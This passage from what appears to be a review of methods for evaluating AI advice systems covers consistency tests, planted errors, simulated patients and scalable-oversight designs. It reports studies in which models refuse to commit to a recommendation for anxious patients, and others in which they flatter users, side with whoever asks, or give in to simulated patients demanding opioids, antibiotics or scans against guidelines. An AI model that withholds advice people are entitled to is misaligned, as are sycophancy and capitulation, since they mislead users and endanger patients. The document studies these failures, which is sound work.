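But people tend to like advice that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people about interpersonal conflicts, including real ones from the participants' own lives. Flattering replies left people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2026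 study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, in which repeated exposure to flattering advice reduced people's satisfaction with human contact. People can reasonably rate such replies highly, since support feels good and may be what some of them came for, but an evaluator who ranked systems by these ratings would favour the one that did more harm to the relationships.

The evidence that flattery changes what people do later is weaker. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between a model's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. When they split sycophancy into its parts, they found that people followed advice more often after conversations with more flattery or more attempts by the model to win approval. However, they made this split after seeing the first result, and participants who seek compliments may also be more likely to follow advice.

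The same trial also suggests that people's approval of advice is a poor guide to whether they will follow it. Participants rated how concrete, safe and valuable the advice was right after the conversation, and none of these ratings clearly predicted whether they would follow it. Their stated intention to follow the advice did predict this, as did finding the advice surprising.

Ratings can also rise when the advice hasn't improved. In the five-day study, people found the chatbot more useful and more competent with each session, whether or not it was personalised, but they rated its replies as equally appropriate throughout. Familiarity may explain the rise, or people may have learned to ask better questions. The analysis left out people who quit before the fifth day, but that can't explain the rise among those who stayed. Comparing a new system's first-day ratings with those of a system people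 have used for a week will therefore put the new system at a disadvantage.

More specific questions would make ratings more useful. "Did the reply get anything wrong about your situation?" gives users less room to reward flattery than a request for one to five stars, and the evaluator can check their answers against the transcript. It also helps to ask users which way they are leaning before they see any advice. If they give a system 4.6 stars when it agrees with their leaning and 2.9 when it doesn't, its average rating mostly reflects how often it agrees. The evaluator can report the two figures separately, along with how often the system disagreed. A system that never disagrees may be giving in to users, and evaluators can also test for this with simulated patients who press for a treatment.

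## Consistency tests, planted errors and simulated people

User ratings and later outcomes depend on real decisions, which an evaluator can do little to control, but the evaluator can control a test question. They can ask it twice in different words, plant an error in a good answer, simulate the person asking, or choose a question that experts have already settled. The first test works without a correct answer because the evaluator only compares the two replies. The other tests need a correct answer, which the evaluator creates or takes from experts.

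### Asking the same question twice

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes judging a model by whether its answers to related questions are consistent. Its examples include chess positions and forecasts, which have a correct answer that nobody knows yet. The method also works where no correct answer exists. If nothing changes about the woman with the bad knee or what she has said, the advice should be the same whether the system reads that 97 of 100 patients avoid a serious complication or that three have one. The order of the options shouldn't matter either.

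The violation rate is the share of cases in which a system breaks such a rule. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) distinguishes a global rate, which includes every case, from a conditional rate, which leaves out the cases to which the rule doesn't apply:

$$\text{conditional violation rate}=\frac{\text{cases in which the system broke the rule}}{\text{cases to which the rule applied}}.$$

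Suppose the rule is that a system that recommends surgery after reading about the 97 must also recommend it after reading about the three. The system recommends surgery to 20 of 100 patients under the first wording, but drops the recommendation for ten of them under the second. The global rate is 10% (ten of 100 patients), and the conditional rate is 50% (ten of 20). The conditional rate better describes how fragile a recommendation for surgery is.

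An evaluator should also report how often the advice changes per pair of wordings, because the same system would look worse on a test with more rewordings. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of changing the advice, ten rewordings will change it at least once for 40% of patients.

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the evaluator needs repeated runs for comparison. For example, *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on four hospital decisions with no single correct answer, in five separate sessions.

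### How much the wording changes the advice

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 invented decisions about health, money, education and careers, and legal rights. Each decision had a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of turning out well. The prompt stated either the chance of success or the equivalent chance of failure, and the model answered yes, no or uncertain.

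The answer changed in 32.4% of cases, and the rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o mini. Only 0.63% of cases switched between yes and no. In the most common change, a model was uncertain when it read about success and answered no when it read about failure. This can still affect what people do. If the man with the job offer has to reply by Friday, he would turn the job down if he followed a "no", but could still accept it after an "uncertain".

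In a smaller test with three of the models, Zhang and colleagues found that repeating the same prompt changed the answer 7.1% of the time, while switching between the probability of success and the probability of failure changed it 34.3% of the time. Stating both probabilities reduced this to 6.7%, about the same as repeating the prompt. Telling the models to base their answer on the underlying probabilities reduced it only to 22.8%. A delegated system could therefore require its workers to report both figures, such as 80% with relief and 20% without.

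The effect was smaller in *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), which asked whether treatments work. For questions in plain language, average agreement about the direction of the evidence was 75.5% at baseline and 71.9% with framing. Whether a treatment works is a factual question, whereas the models in the other study had to judge whether a chance was good enough to take.

Other details can change the advice too. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, adding demographic details to dental cases changed the treatment plan in 2.0% to 9.0% of comparisons, depending on the model. *The Average Patient* (2026) cites evidence that the order and labels of the options affect how language models answer surveys. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, two people sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around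 the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

### When the advice should change

A system that recommends surgery to everybody never breaks any of these rules. Consistency is therefore necessary for good advice but far from sufficient.

The evaluator also needs pairs of questions for which the advice should change, to catch a system that ignores what it reads. In the expected-utility example, raising the chance of pain relief from 80% to 90% should lead the system to recommend surgery to the second woman, who looks after her sick husband. Lowering it to 60% should leave the advice to the first woman unchanged. The evaluator can report how often the system changed its advice when it should have, and how often it did so when it shouldn't have. The scoring should allow some tolerance for close decisions, since switching between two nearly equal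 options makes little difference to the person.

A change in advice is justified if the new wording adds information about the facts or about what the person wants, though this isn't always easy to tell. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three models on 67 cases of brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. No model hedged when the prompt described the patient in the third person. When the patient spoke in the first person and expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude declined to commit to a recommendation in 13 cases. The switch from "she" to "I" doesn't justify different advice, but the anxiety may, because it suggests what would bother the patient. Even so, asking her about it would help her more than withholding a recommendation.

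In doubtful cases, an evaluator can look at how much people change their advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) uses physicians as the benchmark for how sensitive models are to changes such as removing the patient's gender or making the message's tone more colourful.

The evaluator can also have a delegated system break the question down in two ways, for instance once by option and once by what the patient cares about. If the advice differs, comparing the two trees of subquestions may reveal why. For example, one tree may have left out the question of who will lift the husband.

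Consistency tests can also detect flattery. *ELEPHANT* (2025) points out that requests for personal advice often contain no explicit belief, so an evaluator can't just check whether a model gives up a correct answer to please the user. But the evaluator can ask about the job offer once as the man and once as his partner, who wants to stay. If the system tells each of them that they are right, and their different interests don't explain the two answers, the system is probably siding with whoever asks. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that models may affirm both sides of the same moral conflict, depending on who is asking.

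### Planting errors to test the scoring method

Planted errors can show whether a panel, rubric or autograder detects bad reasoning. The evaluator copies a tree that experts consider sound and introduces one error into the copy, for example by changing the chance of pain relief from 80% to 60% or deleting the sub-question about who will care for the husband. The evaluator then uses the scoring method to mark the original and the copy separately.

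Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, calculates a detection rate that allows for false alarms:

$$\Delta=\frac{b_{10}-b_{01}}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $b_{10}$ counts the pairs in which the judge flags only the spoiled copy, and $b_{01}$ counts those in which the judge flags only the original. The score equals the share of spoiled copies flagged minus the share of originals flagged. Without subtracting the share of originals, a judge who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

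The table shows invented results for 100 knee trees. Each tree has one copy with a wrong probability and another with a missing sub-question. For the rubric, a flag means a score below a pass mark the evaluator set in advance.

| Scoring method | Originals flagged | Wrong probability flagged | Missing sub-question flagged | Δ, wrong probability | Δ, missing sub-question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
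| Expert panel | 10 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Rubric | 10 | 12 | 70 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Autograder | 70 | 85 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The autograder flags the most errors of both kinds, but only because it flags nearly everything. The rubric has a criterion about care at home, so it catches most missing sub-questions, but it has no criterion for the exact probability. Given these results, an evaluator would use the panel to check figures and the rubric to check for omissions.

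*EngTrace* (2025) counts an error as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and not the original. This score is $b_{10}/n$ without the subtraction used in $\Delta$, so it overstates how well a careless judge detects errors. A judge who flagged half of all steps at random would appear to catch 25% of the errors, while $\Delta$ would be zero on average.

### What graders miss

Ghafouri planted 416 errors in the work of AI agents that looked up laboratory results and ordered treatments in a test medical records system. Six language models then judged the work. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish correct runs from those with an error that left the answer unchanged, because the two looked identical. When they also saw the agents' actions and the record data, they flagged only 7% of the correct runs, and $\Delta$ rose to 0.81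 for errors that left the answer unchanged.

The judges did no better overall when they also saw the agents' own reasoning, and they became worse at noticing misreported values. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory check. A grader who reads only the final advice on the knee could similarly overlook a missing sub-question.

Rubrics can miss planted errors. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, added one of 13 kinds of medical error to AI replies and graded both versions with the rubrics of three medical tests. The most common result was a tie. HealthBench's rubrics did best, with 0.599 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since ties count as half, the original scored higher than the altered copy only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower.

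Clinicians who reviewed a sample considered 80% of the errors serious enough to change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly that wrong doses could do so, but the rubrics were especially poor at detecting them, because rubric writers can't anticipate every number a reply might get wrong. Checking each claim against search results caught many of the errors the rubrics missed, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original replies. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the originals.

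Human experts miss planted errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. An evaluator should therefore plant errors of several sizes and report detection rates separately for those that would reverse the advice.

Planted changes can also test the step that combines the replies. In Xie, Zhang and colleagues' *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models played senior roles, such as a judge who rules on lawyers' arguments. When one lawyer misstated a fact that the judge could check in the record, the error reached only 2.9% of the rulings. The models did worse at preserving caveats. When they chaired a parliamentary inquiry, 20% to 65% of their citations of a claim, depending on the model, dropped both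 limitations that witnesses had attached to it.

In a third role, models decided whether to accept scientific papers. When a majority of vague reviews contradicted the paper's real outcome, the models sided with that majority in 20% to 71% of cases. Some would have made the same decision from the paper alone, so the reviews don't account for all of these cases. Instructions that spelled out the duties of the role lowered the average from 48% to 28%. For the knee tree, an evaluator could add to a worker's reply that the complication rate comes from younger patients, then check whether the final advice still mentions this.

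### Simulated people with preset values

An evaluator can also create a correct answer by inventing the person. The evaluator writes down how the person rates each possible result, and a language model plays the person without revealing the ratings. The system has to find out what matters by asking. Because the evaluator knows the ratings and the probabilities, the best option follows by calculation, and the score can be how much the advice falls short of it:

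$$\text{shortfall}=EU(\text{best option})-EU(\text{recommended option}).$$

Recommending exercise to the first woman would leave her 0.101 worse off, while recommending surgery to the second would leave her only 0.019 worse off. Measured this way, a mistake about a close decision is less serious than a mistake about a clear one.

*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) uses this method for travel and shopping. Each simulated user has six hidden preferences of differing importance and a formula that scores complete plans. The user can accept a weakness in one respect for a strength in another, but has some deal-breakers. The man with the job offer might similarly accept higher rent for better pay but refuse any move that his partner couldn't make.

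Real people may not have such settled preferences. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), simulated shoppers start out aware of only some of the features that matter to them and learn about others during the conversation. This setup can reward a system for explaining features as well as asking questions, but it still assumes there is a fixed preference to discover.

Simulation also lets an evaluator vary how people express themselves. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) used 500 simulated patients, based on real health records, to test an aid for choosing antidepressants. When the aid matched a patient's words to a medical concept, its first choice was correct 81.9% of the time for patients with proficient health literacy, but 47.6% of the time for those with limited health literacy. Its recommendations were also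 less accurate for patients with limited health literacy, and an average over all patients would have hidden both differences.

The evaluator should include some people who state no preference, to measure each model's default. Basu found that when people stated no preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 on a 1-to-5 scale of aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's averaged 2.0. A system might match cautious patients just because it is cautious with everybody, so the test also needs people with opposite values.

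### Patients who won't take no for an answer

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give in to pressure from simulated patients. Nineteen models each played an emergency doctor. The patient spent ten exchanges asking for opioids for recent back pain, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or a CT scan for a low-risk headache. Guidelines advise against all three, and the models' instructions included those guidelines.

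Across 1,425 conversations, the rate at which models gave in ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini to 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Models agreed to the scan in 44.0% of cases, antibiotics in 37.9% and opioids in 27.2%. A model could do well on average and still be weak on one type of request. GPT-5, for example, never agreed to opioids or antibiotics but ordered the scan 52% of the time. The patient's tactics, such as expressing fear or citing a study, made little difference.

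Three language models judged by majority vote whether the doctor had given in. Their verdicts on 95 conversations agreed almost perfectly with those of two physicians (kappas of 0.957 and 0.936). But the models found no evasive answers, while the physicians found them in 5.3% and 10.5% of conversations. This matters for personal advice, where evasive answers may be a more common failure than dangerous ones.

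In this test the correct answer comes from guidelines rather than from the patient's values, so giving in is always a mistake. In a preference-sensitive decision, giving in is sometimes right. An evaluator could run each conversation about the knee twice. In one version the simulated patient only repeats that she doesn't want surgery, and in the other she adds that nobody else can lift her husband. Only the second version adds information that may justify changing the advice.

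### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compared simulated users with real people. The researchers had 1,298 people, most of them helped by a language model, work through medical scenarios, then repeated the experiment with simulated users. The simulated users chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. Real people using the same models chose the right action in less than 44.2% of cases and named a relevant condition in less than 34.5%.

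The simulated users were also too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would handle well, and did not predict at all where real people would name the condition correctly.

Other comparisons found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely acted frustrated or vague, which made the AI agents look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people in four countries. The simulations overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played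 the customer could shift the success rate by up to nine percentage points.

*The Average Patient* found that psychiatric patients simulated by 17 models varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same total score. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. Giving the model a real person's symptom profile to put into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. An evaluator could likewise base simulated knee patients on real patients' ratings, including any unusual combinations of ratings.

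Simulators may still be good enough for comparing systems. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for mathematics tutoring and document writing. An evaluator should use several simulator models and check whether the ranking of systems stays the same.

### Stand-in questions that experts can answer

An evaluator can also test a system with real people by giving them questions that they can't answer but experts can. AI researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model falls between non-experts and experts in ability. The non-experts work with the model without help from experts, who judge the results only at the end. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021 as a way to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*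 (2022) describes an early experiment.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by the gap that remains between non-expert and expert supervision. For an advice system, a similar measure is the share of the gap that it closes:

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{score with the system}-\text{score alone}}{\text{experts' score}-\text{score alone}}.$$

Suppose people answer 45% of the questions correctly alone and 65% with the knee system, while experts answer 85% correctly. The system closes half the gap between people working alone and experts. But if people answer 60% correctly with a direct reply from the same model, splitting up the question adds only five of the 20 points gained.

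The British study of medical scenarios had much the same design, because doctors had agreed on the answers beforehand. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario, but people using them named one less often than the control group did, so the share of the gap closed was negative. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people left out important information in their first message. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of all conversations, but people often left the condition out of their final answer. A test without real users would have missed this problem, though the models were from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions.

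People may also trust a system too readily when it is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines this problem in human judges who know that an AI is usually correct. The stand-in questions should therefore include some that the system gets wrong, so that the evaluator can see whether people notice.

### Whether the results carry over

Planted errors, simulated people and stand-in questions all provide an answer that the original decision lacks. The main objection is that a system that does well on these tests may not do well on decisions without an answer. People can plant only the errors they think of, and real mistakes include ones nobody has thought of. A simulated person has ratings that a system can discover, but the woman with the bad knee may still be forming hers. A stand-in question, such as whether a hot, swollen knee needs urgent care, has an answer because it doesn't require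 weighing her pain against her husband's needs.

Evidence from another field supports the objection. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that uses a score to decide whether to withhold an AI's answer to a database question. The system withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors of the kinds that a language model had to judge, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the AI had produced by itself. The higher figures overstate how well the system detected planted errors, because it also withheld at least a third of the unchanged answers.

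Defenders of these tests can reply that failing one is informative even if passing isn't. A grader who misses an obvious planted error will probably miss subtler real ones, and so will a system that forgets what a simulated patient has just told it. This argument is convincing for graders but less so for simulated people, because Seshadri and colleagues found that simulations sometimes make a system look worse than it is.

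An evaluator can look for evidence that results from planted errors and stand-in questions carry over. For planted errors, experts could read a few hundred real trees in full and list the mistakes they find, and the evaluator could then check how many of those mistakes the scoring method catches. For stand-in questions, the evaluator could start with cases on which an expert panel is unanimous, then move to cases that divide the panel more and more. If the delegated system's lead over a direct answer holds steady as agreement falls, that lead is more likely to persist where there is no agreement at all.

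The best evidence for using simulated people would be that they correctly predict the result of a randomized trial with real people. The evaluator would publish the simulations' ranking of the systems before the trial, which would then test whether people using higher-ranked systems make better-informed choices that fit their own values. The trial should include more than two systems, because a random guess would rank two correctly half the time, but five only once in 120 tries.
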